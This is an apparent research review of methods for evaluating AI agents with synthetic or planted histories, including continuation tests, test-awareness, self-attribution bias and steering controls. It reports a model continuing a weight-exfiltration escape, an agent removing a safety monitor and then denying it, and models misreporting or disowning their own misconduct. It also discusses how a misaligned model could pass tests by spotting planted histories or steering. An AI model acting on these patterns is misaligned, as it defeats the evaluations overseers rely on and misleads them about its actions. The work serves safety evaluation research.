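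Counting these runs as unsafe doesn't mean the resulting rate predicts behaviour in real use. For a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which correctly recognised most of its test environments as artificial, the rate in a real environment could be quite different. An evaluator can include the runs in the total and state in how many of them the model claimed the environment was simulated, so that readers can see how much the result depends on them.

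When a model suspects a test, its safe behaviour should count for less than its unsafe behaviour. If the disk-space agent writes that the customer is probably invented and then deletes the second backup, it has shown that it will destroy data based on a guess. The run counts as safe if the agent leaves the backup alone because it thinks an evaluator is watching, but that is little evidence of what it would do on a customer's server.

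## Tests that ask a model to continue misbehaviour

A continuation test gives a model a history in which an agent is already misbehaving and measures whether the model carries on. If the model stops, it is unusually hard to tell why. It may have stopped because the conduct was wrong, because it noticed that it hadn't written the history, or because it suspected a test, which serious misconduct tends to make models do.

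### What the test is for

An agent that works alone for hours may at some point take a harmful step, and the damage then depends on whether it notices and stops. Wang and colleagues developed their continuation test to measure how readily models recover in this way. They argue that a well-aligned model should always return to behaving properly when its context shows misconduct under way, and that developers could use the same kind of history in training.

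The chance that an agent starts misbehaving and keeps going is:

P(sustained misconduct) = P(starts) × P(continues | it started)

The test measures how often a model continues misconduct that someone else wrote into its history, so it measures the last term only indirectly. Suppose the disk-space agent, with no scripted history, deletes a customer's backup without asking in one run out of 1,000. If it deletes a second backup in 10% of continuation tests, an evaluator would expect it to delete both in about one run in 10,000. But if it deletes a second backup in 80% of the runs in which it really deleted the first, the true rate is eight in 10,000.

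### Claude Opus 4 and the escape it believed it had begun

Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model would generally continue an escape once it believed it had started one. An escape meant copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company's servers.

In one scenario, according to the system message, the model had already copied itself to a rented server without Anthropic's authorisation, and a file held notes on its earlier efforts. The user wrote only "Continue." The model read the notes and followed them without questioning whether it should.

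Starting an escape was much rarer and harder to elicit than continuing one. It generally happened when the model was about to undergo clearly harmful retraining and an outside service seemed ready to keep its weights safe. Anthropic saw the model's readiness to continue an escape as excessive deference to the user, in this case a past instance of the model. Ordinary training had hardly penalised this readiness, and the company added specific countermeasures very late, so the released model still largely behaved this way.

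The scenario doesn't isolate the effect of a history of misbehaviour, because its system message also ordered the model to continue. Opus 4 may have been obeying that order as much as continuing a plan it took to be its own. Notes left by an earlier agent can also lead a model to continue misbehaviour without such an order. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that fresh agents with neutral instructions sometimes carried out harmful goals that an earlier agent had left in its memory.

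### How the 2026 test works

In the test by Wang and colleagues, the misconduct is in the assistant's own messages and tool calls. The 500 transcripts came from STRIDE, a method described by Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, who used it to make practice material for software that watches agents for scheming. The procedure has six steps:

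1. A scenario sets out the environment, the user's task and a misaligned goal, such as stealing model weights, sabotaging research or reading data without permission.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the whole run in a single response, including the tool output.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 rates how likely it is that the transcript came from a real sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The transcript goes through further revisions until it passes a threshold.
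4. The evaluators list the messages that contain evidence of misconduct, pick one at random from the last quarter of that list, and cut the transcript just before it.
5. The tested model receives everything before the cut as its own past, along with the original tools, and writes one reply.
6. Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether the reply continues the misconduct, and whether it confesses to what came before.

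The realism check assesses whether the setting is believable, but not whether the model under test could plausibly have written the transcript. A transcript with convincing error messages can pass and still sound like Gemini to a Claude or GPT model. Storf and colleagues chose Gemini to write the transcripts partly because it seldom refused to simulate scheming, and they did not adapt the text to the style of the model under test. Their STRIDE transcripts are also short, with a median of 12 turns and about 4,500 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about misconduct late in a long run.

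The grading rules are lenient in that a reply counts as aligned if it simply returns to the user's legitimate task. It counts as a confession if it calls the earlier actions wrong, apologises for them, alerts the user to them, or refuses to go on and explains why. The model doesn't have to accept that it took those actions.

In the disk-space case, an agent that deletes the second backup fails. An agent that stops and tells the company about the first deletion passes. An agent that moves on to clearing temporary files also passes, although the company still doesn't know that its backup is gone.

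A single reply is also a small sample of behaviour. A model that clears temporary files now might delete the second backup two messages later. Some harmless replies come from models that have lost track of the task, so a weak model's score could partly reflect confusion.

### Newer models mostly stop, but few confess

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, while the much older Claude 3 Haiku did so in about 58%. Wang and colleagues found that a model's release date predicted its score better than its size did. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is larger than Haiku 4.5 but scored about 76%.

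Confessions were much less common. Claude Opus 4.5 confessed in about 48% of cases, Haiku 4.5 in about 38% and Sonnet 4.5 in about 17%, while most models confessed in less than 10%. Haiku 4.5 must therefore have stopped without confessing in at least 54% of cases.

A model that doesn't confess may still have seen that something was wrong. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated to satisfy a test that conflicted with the written specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning, but what the agents then told the user varied widely by model.

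Later models won't necessarily do better. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but was slightly more susceptible to prefills.

### Four explanations for a good score

Wang and colleagues list four reasons why a model might score well. It might be more inclined to return to good conduct, which is what the test is meant to measure. It might be better at recognising that the earlier actions were wrong, for instance by keeping track of what the user had allowed. It might recognise that it didn't write the earlier text and disregard it. Or it might recognise that it is being tested. They describe the last two as direct threats to interpreting the scores as a measure of alignment.

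All four lead to the same passing reply in the disk-space test, but they predict different behaviour on a real customer's server.

| Explanation | Why the agent spares the second backup in the test | What it would do after really deleting the first |
|---|---|---|
| Better alignment | It won't delete backups without permission | Stop, and probably tell the company |
| Better recognition of wrongdoing | It sees that the first deletion broke the company's rule | Stop once it sees this |
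| Recognition of inserted text | It doesn't treat the deletion as part of its own plan | Possibly continue, because the record is its own |
| Recognition of a test | It expects someone to judge its next step | Possibly continue, unless the real server also looks like a test |

The explanations also predict different rankings of models. If recognising wrongdoing is the main factor, the most capable models should score best, especially where the misconduct is subtle, whereas the models best at detecting inserted text should lead if that ability matters most.

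Neither prediction fits the two Claude 4.5 models. Haiku 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, although it is smaller and was worse at spotting planted text in absurd styles. Wang and colleagues suggest that Haiku did better because its safety training was more recent. That is plausible, but Anthropic released the two models only weeks apart, and a comparison of two models is weak evidence.

GPT-5.2's result fits the fourth explanation at least as well as the first, since the model recognised nearly all of OpenAI's tests for scheming when asked. If it also recognised the continuation test, its 94% may partly reflect how it behaves under observation. A model can be both well aligned and suspicious, in which case we can't tell from its score which of the two kept it from continuing the misbehaviour.

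### The 88% has no false-positive rate

After the model's reply, Wang and colleagues asked it whether it had generated the earlier messages or someone had inserted them, "similar to a prefill attack". The model had to answer "me" or "not me" at once. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of cases, and GPT-5.2 often did too.

Every one of these answers was correct, since Opus 4.5 had written none of the transcripts. But a model that disowned every record of serious misconduct, including its own, would have been correct too. If f is the share of its own misconduct that Opus 4.5 would wrongly disown, its balanced accuracy is:

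balanced accuracy = ½ × (100% − f + 88%)

This is 94% if f is zero, but 50%, no better than guessing, if f is also 88%. The researchers could not estimate f because they had no transcripts of egregious misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself.

A comparison with harmless runs suggests that f could be high. The attribution experiment's simulated agent tasks were harmless counterparts of the tasks in the continuation test, and its standard question was similar. Opus 4.5 scored 50% on these tasks, so it couldn't tell its own runs from foreign ones. The misconduct itself may therefore account for much of the 88%. But the two sets of transcripts also came from different software, and STRIDE's invented tool output may have looked more artificial.

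Real transcripts of serious misconduct are still scarce. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists only 25 real incidents that involved both deception and overreach, meaning that the agent knowingly exceeded its task. These incidents are spread across models and sources, but estimating a false-positive rate requires many transcripts from one model.

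Examples of serious misconduct by models have become slightly more available. Anthropic has published a transcript of a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took misaligned actions on the real internet. It has also collected case studies of leading models that altered records or hid a code change in simulations. Milder misconduct is easier to find, as in GLM 5.2's runs in the reconstruction of the Hugging Face breach. An evaluator could ask GLM 5.2 who wrote those runs, but the answers wouldn't show how Opus 4.5 would respond to a record of itself trying to steal weights.

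### Recognition or denial

In this test, a model can correctly answer "not me" for three different reasons. It might notice that the wording isn't its own. It might reason that it would never steal weights, so someone else must have done so. Or it might deny responsibility for the act without any evidence of another author.

If a model judges from its own character whether it committed the misconduct in its history, that judgment is only as reliable as its view of itself, which can be flattering. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they usually respond to their own mistakes. They chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of answers, but it made up only 22.9% of the self-corrections in their actual runs. A model with such a view of itself would sincerely deny misconduct that it had committed.

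Models also misreport what they have really done. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), four open-weight models sometimes took an unauthorised action after reading the fact that ruled it out. Of the reports they gave after such violations, 5% were false for Gemma 4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse. Qwen3.8 and Muse committed violations in only 2% and 3% of episodes, so their high rates are based on rare events. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and later wrongly said that it had not, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. These cases make it plausible that a model would give a false account of real misconduct, though none of these models made the more extreme claim that it had not written its own transcript.

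Opus 4.5's scores are hard to explain as simple denial. If the 48% and the 88% come from the same 500 transcripts, then in at least 36% of them the model pointed out the misconduct and later said that it had not written the earlier messages. A model trying to avoid blame would have had less reason to mention the misconduct. But a model that wanted to look good would also point out the misconduct and attribute it to someone else.

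On the serious short questions, by contrast, Opus 4.5 almost never suggested that anyone else had written the text it rejected. The continuation test explicitly mentioned that the text might have been inserted and required a one-word answer, which may have given the model an explanation it wouldn't have reached by itself.

Wang and colleagues also cite Khullar and colleagues (2026), who found that models rate actions more favourably when the actions appear to be their own. A model that recognised that it had not written the history might therefore condemn the actions in it more readily than if it had taken them itself, which would inflate both scores.

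### What a misaligned model would need to do to pass

Wang and colleagues argue that a misaligned model would find it difficult to pass consistently. It would have to do three things:

- reliably tell misconduct that it had begun itself from misconduct that someone had planted;
- never flag its own misconduct by accident, at any step of any real run;
- reliably flag the misconduct in planted histories.

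A model would have to meet these demanding conditions to get a perfect record on both sides, but it could score well without meeting them all. A model that continued misconduct when it believed the history was its own and stopped otherwise would stop in 88% of the tests if its verdicts matched Opus 4.5's. Sonnet 4.5 stopped in 76% and GPT-5.2 in 94%. The model wouldn't need to flag anything, since silently returning to the user's task counts as aligned.

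Such a model would also need to reach its judgement unprompted, before it acted. There is little evidence that models do this, since they seldom identify foreign text unless someone suggests it might be there. The 88% therefore means that an evaluator can't rule out that a model meets the first condition, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.5 passed by recognising the histories.

A model might stop misbehaving whenever it had any doubt about who wrote the history, because mistaking some of its own runs for planted ones would only make it miss a few real opportunities to misbehave. It would then get the same test result as a model with good values. A model could also produce this result without a strategy. If unfamiliar text makes it less certain of what comes next, it may return to its usual careful habits in the test and still continue misbehaving in a run that it wrote itself.

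A capable model can continue its own real misconduct. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic returned it to the published transcript, which was its own history apart from a few edits. It is unknown whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if Gemini had written a similar history.

Suppose the disk-space agent leaves the second backup intact in 470 of 500 continuation tests. The evaluator has learned that the agent rarely continues misconduct just because its history contains some, a failure Opus 4 showed in 2025. But the evaluator still doesn't know whether the agent would stop after deleting a backup itself, or admit the deletion to the customer.

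## Separating suspicion from the effect of unfamiliar text

A synthetic history can make an agent act more or less safely even if the agent never considers that it might be in a test. The off-policy conditioning effect is the change in behaviour that unfamiliar text causes by itself. An evaluator who gets a low unsafe-action rate from a synthetic history needs to know how much of it comes from this effect and how much from suspicion, because the remedies differ. More realistic tool output might remove the suspicion, but it wouldn't make the assistant's messages more like the model's own.

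### How a history changes behaviour with no thought of a test

An agent that finds an unauthorised deletion in its disk-space history could react in several ways that have nothing to do with tests:

- It may imitate the earlier turns. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, so a record with one deletion can make another more likely.
- It may try to stay consistent. If it has apparently decided that the backup could go, it may defend that decision rather than reopen it.
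- It may inherit a mistake. If an earlier message wrongly says that the company keeps copies elsewhere, the agent may delete the second backup in good faith.
- It may become less certain what to do next, since text by another writer raises a model's uncertainty. Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that even a model prefilled with desirable reasoning is in an unfamiliar state and may not behave as it naturally would.
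- It may return to its usual preference. An agent that normally asks before deleting anything may just ask, whatever the record shows.

Imitation, consistency and inherited mistakes make a second deletion more likely, while a return to the usual preference makes it less likely. Greater uncertainty could push the likelihood in either direction. A small overall effect may therefore be the sum of large effects that cancel out.

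Some of these reactions depend mainly on what the history contains, and others on who wrote it. For example, an agent can imitate an earlier deletion whether it made the deletion itself or someone scripted it. If an evaluator compares a clean run by the tested model with a scripted run full of misconduct, both the content and the author have changed, so the evaluator can't tell which caused a difference in behavior.

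### Planted errors in a long calculation

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, changed the content of a history and kept everything else the same. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of a set of five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn gave the model one word to look up, and the model had to add its number to a running total and state the new total. In the main experiment, the models answered without reasoning first.

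Accuracy fell as the conversation went on, possibly because the context was getting longer or because the model was reading more of its own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

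After an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate after an error-free history but still got worse as the errors increased. The researchers call this self-conditioning and report that it also affects agents in more realistic benchmarks, such as simulated shopping.

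Suspicion is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to grow with the number of errors and make the models worse at addition. Authorship can't explain the differences either, since all the histories were artificial, including the error-free one.

By contrast, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer rather than the most likely continuation. The models also couldn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove the effect, and asking them to check their work did not fully remove it.

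This is only partly reassuring for agent tests. An agent on a server can't ignore its history the way a model can ignore old sums. Many recent models also keep their earlier reasoning, so in a real run they could build on the reasoning behind a mistake. A synthetic history usually lacks that reasoning, so it might lead to less imitation than a real run with the same actions.

### Mistakes carried over from earlier replies

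Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* and removed the chatbot's earlier replies from real conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered users' later questions with either the full history or a reduced one. GPT-5, which judged the answers, often rated them at least as good as those with the full history when a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier reply. Quality fell modestly when a bare placeholder replaced each reply.

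The earlier replies could also make later responses worse. A language model checked 729 of GPT-5.2's responses and found that 104 of them, about 14%, wrongly carried something over from earlier replies. In one example from the study, a user asked for code that used one method of mapping data and later asked for a different method. The model wrote correct code when the earlier reply was left out of its context, but when the reply was included, it kept a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug.

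The tested models did not write most of the assistant replies in these histories, although the paper's title suggests they did. The researchers kept the replies already in the conversation logs, and fed models their own replies only in additional experiments. For GPT-5.2, the main setup was therefore much like a safety test that replays another model's transcript, and GPT-5.2 adopted mistakes from text it had not written.

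To check whether length alone caused the problems, the researchers took responses with the three most common kinds of carry-over and replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. When GPT-5.2 answered again, every labelled problem had disappeared. This rules out length alone as the cause, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model can't repeat a mistake that is no longer in its context, and some of the problems might have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered a second time with the original history.

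In one conversation containing the replacement text, GPT-5.2 noticed the irrelevant passages and apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It treated the text the researchers had inserted as its own mistake and didn't mention tampering or a test. This is a single case that the researchers found while checking outputs by hand, but it shows that even obviously foreign text doesn't always make a model suspicious.

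### Leniency towards one's own actions

Pressure to stay consistent is harder to observe than a copied mistake. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) looked for it by showing models the same action either in a user's message, as something to assess, or in an assistant turn, as if the model had just taken it.

Models judged actions more favourably when those actions appeared in the assistant's turn. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material it was working on). Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had apparently leaked them itself.

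The effect was usually much stronger when the model had written the text itself. In a fresh context, models' ratings distinguished code that passed its tests from code that failed, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when models rated code they had written in their previous turn, but stayed at 0.99 when the code in that position came from another model. However, in 200 computer-use scenarios that the tested models had not written, such as phishing emails, models still rated some actions as less risky when the actions appeared to be their own.

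An agent may therefore be quicker to stop after a scripted deletion than after one it made itself, even if it doesn't suspect the deletion was scripted. This is plausible but untested, because Khullar and colleagues measured ratings in short exchanges and did not study later actions or long agent runs.

### Going back to the usual answer

The planted-answer experiment by Wang and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that models return to their usual preferences. Opus 4.5 often did so while claiming the planted text as its own. When the planted text was a complete earlier answer to a harmless question, 53% of the replies in which Opus 4.5 resisted it gave the model's normal answer without acknowledging the earlier one. The researchers caution that this habit is difficult to distinguish from real awareness of the insertion without access to a model's internals.

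Text that a model didn't write can also affect its performance on ordinary tasks. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which one model wrote the start of a conversation and another took over. The change in the second model's score depended on which two models were paired and on their order. A switch that hurt performance in one direction could be harmless or even helpful in the other. Switches between versions of GPT-5 made almost no difference.

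In a test where instructions accumulated over several turns, switching models mainly affected whether the second model followed all of them. The disk-space agent also has a standing instruction, to ask before deleting backups. It might follow that instruction more or less reliably just because another model wrote the earlier turns.

### Two paths from history to behaviour

A synthetic history can affect an agent's next action in two ways. The effect is direct when the agent imitates the earlier turns, inherits their mistakes, becomes less certain or returns to its habits. It is indirect when the history makes the agent suspect a test and that suspicion changes what it does. If an agent recognises that the text isn't its own but attributes it to a previous model or an attacker, the effect is still direct, because the agent doesn't believe anyone is testing it.

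Separating the paths takes four measurements. Let Y(h, s) be the unsafe-action rate with history h, which is either the model's own or synthetic, and with suspicion s, which the evaluator either leaves alone or suppresses. Then:

total effect = Y(synthetic, left alone) − Y(own, left alone)

direct effect = Y(synthetic, suppressed) − Y(own, suppressed)

suspicion-carried effect = total effect − direct effect

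A negative number means that the synthetic history makes the agent look safer.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose an evaluator measures how often the disk-space agent deletes a second backup, and gets these invented results:

| | Own history | Synthetic history | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion left alone | 9% | 3% | −6 points |
| Suspicion suppressed | 10% | 7% | −3 points |

The total effect of the synthetic history is −6 points. The direct effect, which remains when the evaluator suppresses suspicion, is −3 points. The other −3 points come from suspicion.

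Comparing the columns gives the same result. Suppressing suspicion raises the rate by four points with the synthetic history and by one point with the agent's own. Scripting can't explain the one-point rise with the agent's own history, which may occur because the server itself looks artificial. An evaluator who tested only the synthetic history might wrongly attribute all four points to scripting.

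In this example, the best estimate of the agent's behaviour in real use is 10%, because there it has its own history and no reason to suspect a test. The ordinary synthetic test gives 3%. Suppressing suspicion raises the estimate to 7%, while using the agent's own history instead raises it to 9%, so replacing the history would improve the estimate more.

Separating the two effects also requires many runs. With 500 runs in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error on the effect carried by suspicion would be about 4.5 points, so an estimate of −3 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect, the evaluator would need about 2,300 runs per condition. The runs should start from many different histories, because continuations of the same history tend to resemble each other. Nobody appears to have published all four measurements for an agent safety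 test.

### What the split assumes

The two histories have to match in everything except where they came from, including the instructions, the agent's actions and the state of the server. If the synthetic history contains a more blatant breach than the genuine one, the direct effect will include the agent's reaction to that breach.

The suppression method also has to remove suspicion completely, which is hard to do. Suppose it removed only half of suspicion's effect for both histories. The rate rose from 9% to 10% with the agent's own history and from 3% to 7% with the synthetic one, so complete suppression would have raised both to 11%. The true direct effect would then be zero, and suspicion would account for the entire six-point gap between the original rates of 9% and 3%.

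Suppression must also not have other effects on behaviour that differ in size between the two columns. For example, it might weaken the agent's tendency to refuse. If that adds two points to both rates in the bottom row, the difference between them is still −3. If it adds two points only to the rate with the synthetic history, the direct effect will look smaller than it is.

Even if all these conditions hold, the "suspicion-carried" effect may not come from greater suspicion. The synthetic history might make the agent no more suspicious than its own history does, but lead it to act more cautiously on the same amount of suspicion, for example because it feels no commitment to the earlier deletion. Three points would still be counted as the effect of suspicion. To rule this out, the evaluator also has to measure how much suspicion each history produces.

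The evaluator decides at random which runs get the suppression, so they don't need to assume that suspicious and unsuspicious runs are otherwise alike. They would need to assume this if they sorted runs by whether the model mentioned a test.

### Choosing a control

Evaluators have several ways to approximate these comparisons. Each changes one part of the situation and tries to keep another part fixed.

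| Control | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Resume the model's own run | Who wrote the history | The task and the events |
| Reword the history | The voice of the messages | The actions and tool output |
| Present it as another agent's work | Whose past the events appear to be | The events |
| Disclose the insertion | What the model knows about the history | The history |
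| Add test cues to a genuine history | Suspicion | Who wrote the history |
| Steer the model | Suspicion | All the text |

### Resuming the model's own run

If the tested model has already reached the situation of interest in an earlier run, the evaluator can restart it from that point. This removes the unfamiliar text. Comparing the results with those from a synthetic history gives the total effect of using one. The model may still be suspicious, since it can recognise an artificial server even in a run it generated itself.

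*Thought Branches* (2025) tested changes to the reasoning that led models to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Inserting sentences had little effect on how often the models did either, whether the sentences were handwritten, came from another model, or were written by the same model in another context. The effects were much larger when the model generated a new sentence at that point and continued from it, up to a 100% reduction for some kinds of sentence. Inserted sentences often didn't fit the surrounding reasoning, and the model ignored them or soon wrote over them. This may also help explain why Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects when they edited mentions of a test.

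The main weakness of resuming a run is selection bias, because runs in which an agent chose to delete a backup are not typical. The agent may have convinced itself that the rule about backups didn't apply, and that argument remains in the history. If the agent often deletes another backup after the run resumes, the cause could be the argument itself rather than the agent having written it.

In a crossed design, the evaluator takes a real run from each of two models and has both models continue both runs, so each history is genuine for one model and foreign for the other. If each model acts more safely on the other's run, the content of the runs can't explain both results. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) uses a related design for agents that shop, plan travel and search the web. The researchers switch models once, between two sessions, and compare runs with and without the switch on the same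 remaining instructions. An evaluator could adapt this design to test for unsafe actions.

### Rewording the history without changing its actions

An evaluator can have another model rewrite the assistant's messages in a genuine run but leave the commands and their output unchanged. Because the events stay the same, any change in behaviour should come from the new wording. On recent Claude models, editing a message also removes later hidden reasoning, so the evaluator would have to remove the same reasoning from the unedited run.

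In the planted-answer experiment, rewording made Claude models much better at detecting planted text but, on average, hardly affected how often they resisted it. Resistance changed much more in at least one other case. Gemini 3 Flash resisted planted openings 21 percentage points less often when GPT-4o-mini had reworded them. The wording of a history can therefore change behaviour considerably even in a model like this one, whose ability to detect planted text barely depends on wording.

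Rewording can also make foreign text sound more like the tested model. When Opus 4.5 imitated samples of its normal answers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, its detection rate fell almost to zero, but its resistance fell by less. The model evidently keeps some of its tendency to return to a usual answer even when it can no longer tell that the text is foreign, which supports the existence of a direct path.

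Paraphrasing a scripted history in the model's voice still leaves several differences from a history the model wrote itself. An agent's choice of commands is part of its style, but rewording a deletion command risks changing what it does. The paraphrased history may also contain a step the model would not have chosen, and paraphrasing can leave traces of its own.

### Presenting the events as another agent's work

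The evaluator can move the record from the assistant's turns to a user message or a file, and ask the model to take over from the agent that produced it. The model then has the same information about the server but no apparent responsibility for the earlier deletion. If it deletes the second backup just as often, commitment to its own past actions is probably not the cause.

Changing only the stated author of a text isn't enough to separate the two effects. Khullar and colleagues showed models the same insecure code in a user's message and varied what the prompt said about who wrote it. Ratings usually differed by no more than half a point out of ten between prompts that named the model itself, named another model or named no author. They depended much more on where the code appeared and whether the model had actually written it.

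But moving the text out of the assistant's turn changes more than its apparent author. The model is also more certain about its predictions in that turn, so the move could affect behaviour by changing that certainty. A handover can also lead an agent to audit the record, and it might readily report a predecessor's deletion while still hiding one of its own. If the unsafe-action rate falls after the move, the evaluator can't tell whether the cause was weaker commitment to the earlier actions, the new format or the invitation to check another agent's work.

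### Telling the model that the history was inserted

An evaluator could add a short note explaining that the history looks unfamiliar because a different model handled the earlier steps, which is true of many synthetic histories. The note doesn't change the text, so the direct effect of its unfamiliarity should largely remain. But if the model suspected a test only because it couldn't explain the unfamiliar text, its suspicion should fall.

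The note's wording can itself change the model's behavior. Telling the model that an evaluator inserted the history would reveal the test. The warning in the planted-answer experiment described inserted text as an attack and included an instruction not to be steered by it. The rise in Opus 4.5's resistance therefore reflects both the disclosure and the instruction to resist, and doesn't show what a neutral note would do.

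The evaluator can measure the effect of the note itself by also adding it to genuine histories, although it would be false there. If a statement about authorship barely changes how models rate an action, the note may not stop them from treating text in their own turns as their own. An unchanged unsafe-action rate could therefore mean that suspicion played no part or that the model ignored the note. Asking the model afterwards who wrote the earlier steps and whether it suspected a test would help distinguish these cases.

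### Adding test cues to a genuine history

An evaluator can add suspicion to a genuine history instead of trying to remove it from a synthetic one. The disk-space agent resumes its own run, and the next command output contains a hint that someone is testing it, such as a process named after an evaluation tool. The agent wrote all of the assistant text itself, so the change in behaviour from adding the hint measures the effect of suspicion alone. The hint comes after the saved history, so the agent's hidden reasoning stays intact.

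The result can then give a second estimate of how much of the effect comes from suspicion. In the two-by-two example, suppose the agent suspects a test in 10% of runs with its own history. The cue raises this to 50% and lowers the deletion rate from 9% to 5%, so each extra ten points of suspicion lowers the deletion rate by one point. If the agent suspects a test in 40% of runs with the synthetic history, the extra 30 points of suspicion should account for about three of the six points. This agrees with the estimate from suppression, which would make both more believable.

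The calculation assumes that suspicion has the same effect whatever caused it. That may be wrong, because a cue can suggest a test of ability while a history of misconduct suggests a test of safety. The method also works only if suspicion can still increase, but some recent models already consider whether they are in an alignment test in nearly every run.

A badly chosen cue can also change the task. If the second backup is in a folder called "dummy data", deleting it may be reasonable whether or not anyone is testing the agent. The cue should suggest a test without making the action less harmful.

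### Steering the model

Steering can change suspicion without changing a word of the history. At a chosen layer, the evaluator replaces the model's activations H with

H′ = H + αv

where v is a direction associated with test awareness and α sets the strength and sign. Applied to both kinds of history, this supplies the bottom row of the two-by-two table. It requires access to the model's internals, and it may weaken refusal along with suspicion, since some of the same neurons contribute to both.

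A further problem is that models can learn to notice steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models to report whether someone had added a concept to their activations. Before this training, the models reported at most 8.1% of the injections. Afterwards, the best of them, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5% of injections of concepts left out of its training, with no false alarms.

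Detection depended strongly on the strength of the steering. In Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. This roughly fits the researchers' theoretical model, in which the signal available to a detector is

signal-to-noise ratio = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here Σ describes how the activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. Doubling the steering strength doubles the signal, and steering is easier to detect in a direction where activations normally vary little. An evaluator can use weaker steering to avoid detection, but this may leave some of the suspicion in place.

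Noticing the steering did not help the models resist it. On trivia questions where the researchers steered towards a wrong answer, the trained models gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This may be partly because the training had weakened them. Even without steering, the trained version of Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for the original.

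However, steering meant to remove a model's suspicion could create it, because a model that notices interference with its activations has good evidence that it is in an experiment. For an evaluator, this is a greater danger than the model resisting. The low detection rates before training suggest that those models rarely detected steering, but the largest had 70 billion parameters, and more capable models may detect it more often.

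The usual safeguard, steering by the same amount in a random direction, would not reveal this problem. The trained Gemma model correctly dismissed random noise 94% of the time, so it could notice the real intervention and miss the random one. A better comparison would use a meaningful direction unrelated to tests or refusal. If steering towards an unrelated concept changes the deletion rate as much as steering away from test awareness does, the evaluator has no reason to attribute the change to suspicion.

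## Making histories realistic and reporting what remains

An evaluator can also try to make a scripted history harder to tell from a real one. The three main ways to do this differ in who writes the assistant's messages and where the tool replies come from.

| Method | Assistant's earlier messages | Tool replies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A writer copies samples of the tested model's replies | Invented, or kept from a real run | The writer may refuse to produce misconduct |
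| Replay | Usually an older model wrote them in real use | Real up to the point of replay, then simulated | Needs private conversations and misses rare behaviour |
| Full simulation | The tested model writes them during the test | A language model invents them | Long runs that may never reach the situation of interest |

### Imitating the model's own replies

The easiest method is to show the writer examples of the tested model's real answers. In the variant of the planted-answer experiment mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues gave the tested model five of its untampered answers to imitate, using the same five in every trial for each kind of insertion. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for planted reasoning, from 35% to 0% for planted openings, and from 9% to 0% for planted earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4% for reasoning and from 66% to 3% for openings.

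The model needs samples of its own writing because the original instructions for a planted earlier answer called for a few sentences with brief reasoning, which is not how Opus 4.5 usually answers such questions. In the garden example, its untampered reply was just the words "Wildflower garden" in bold, while the planted answer in favour of lawns was five enthusiastic sentences long. The samples presumably showed the writer what length and tone to aim for.

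Resistance fell by less than detection. The zero detection rates also come from a question that required an immediate answer. Wang and colleagues report no results for imitated text when Opus 4.5 could reason first or had a list of signs to look for. Either condition might show that the model can still detect some imitated text.

Imitation did not help in the message-replacement experiment, which differed from this one in three ways:

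- **Samples or instructions.** The writer of the planted answers saw real examples, while the writer of the replacements had only an instruction to copy a style.
- **Whose style.** The planted answers imitated the model that would later judge them. The replacement messages imitated some other model, although the messages around them came from older public datasets. Even a perfect imitation would not have matched its neighbours.
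- **What the model had to judge.** It judged its own authorship in one experiment and consistency with the neighbouring messages in the other.

The results therefore don't conflict. An evaluator who rewrites one message in a real run should take samples from that run, so that the new message matches both the tested model and the messages next to it.

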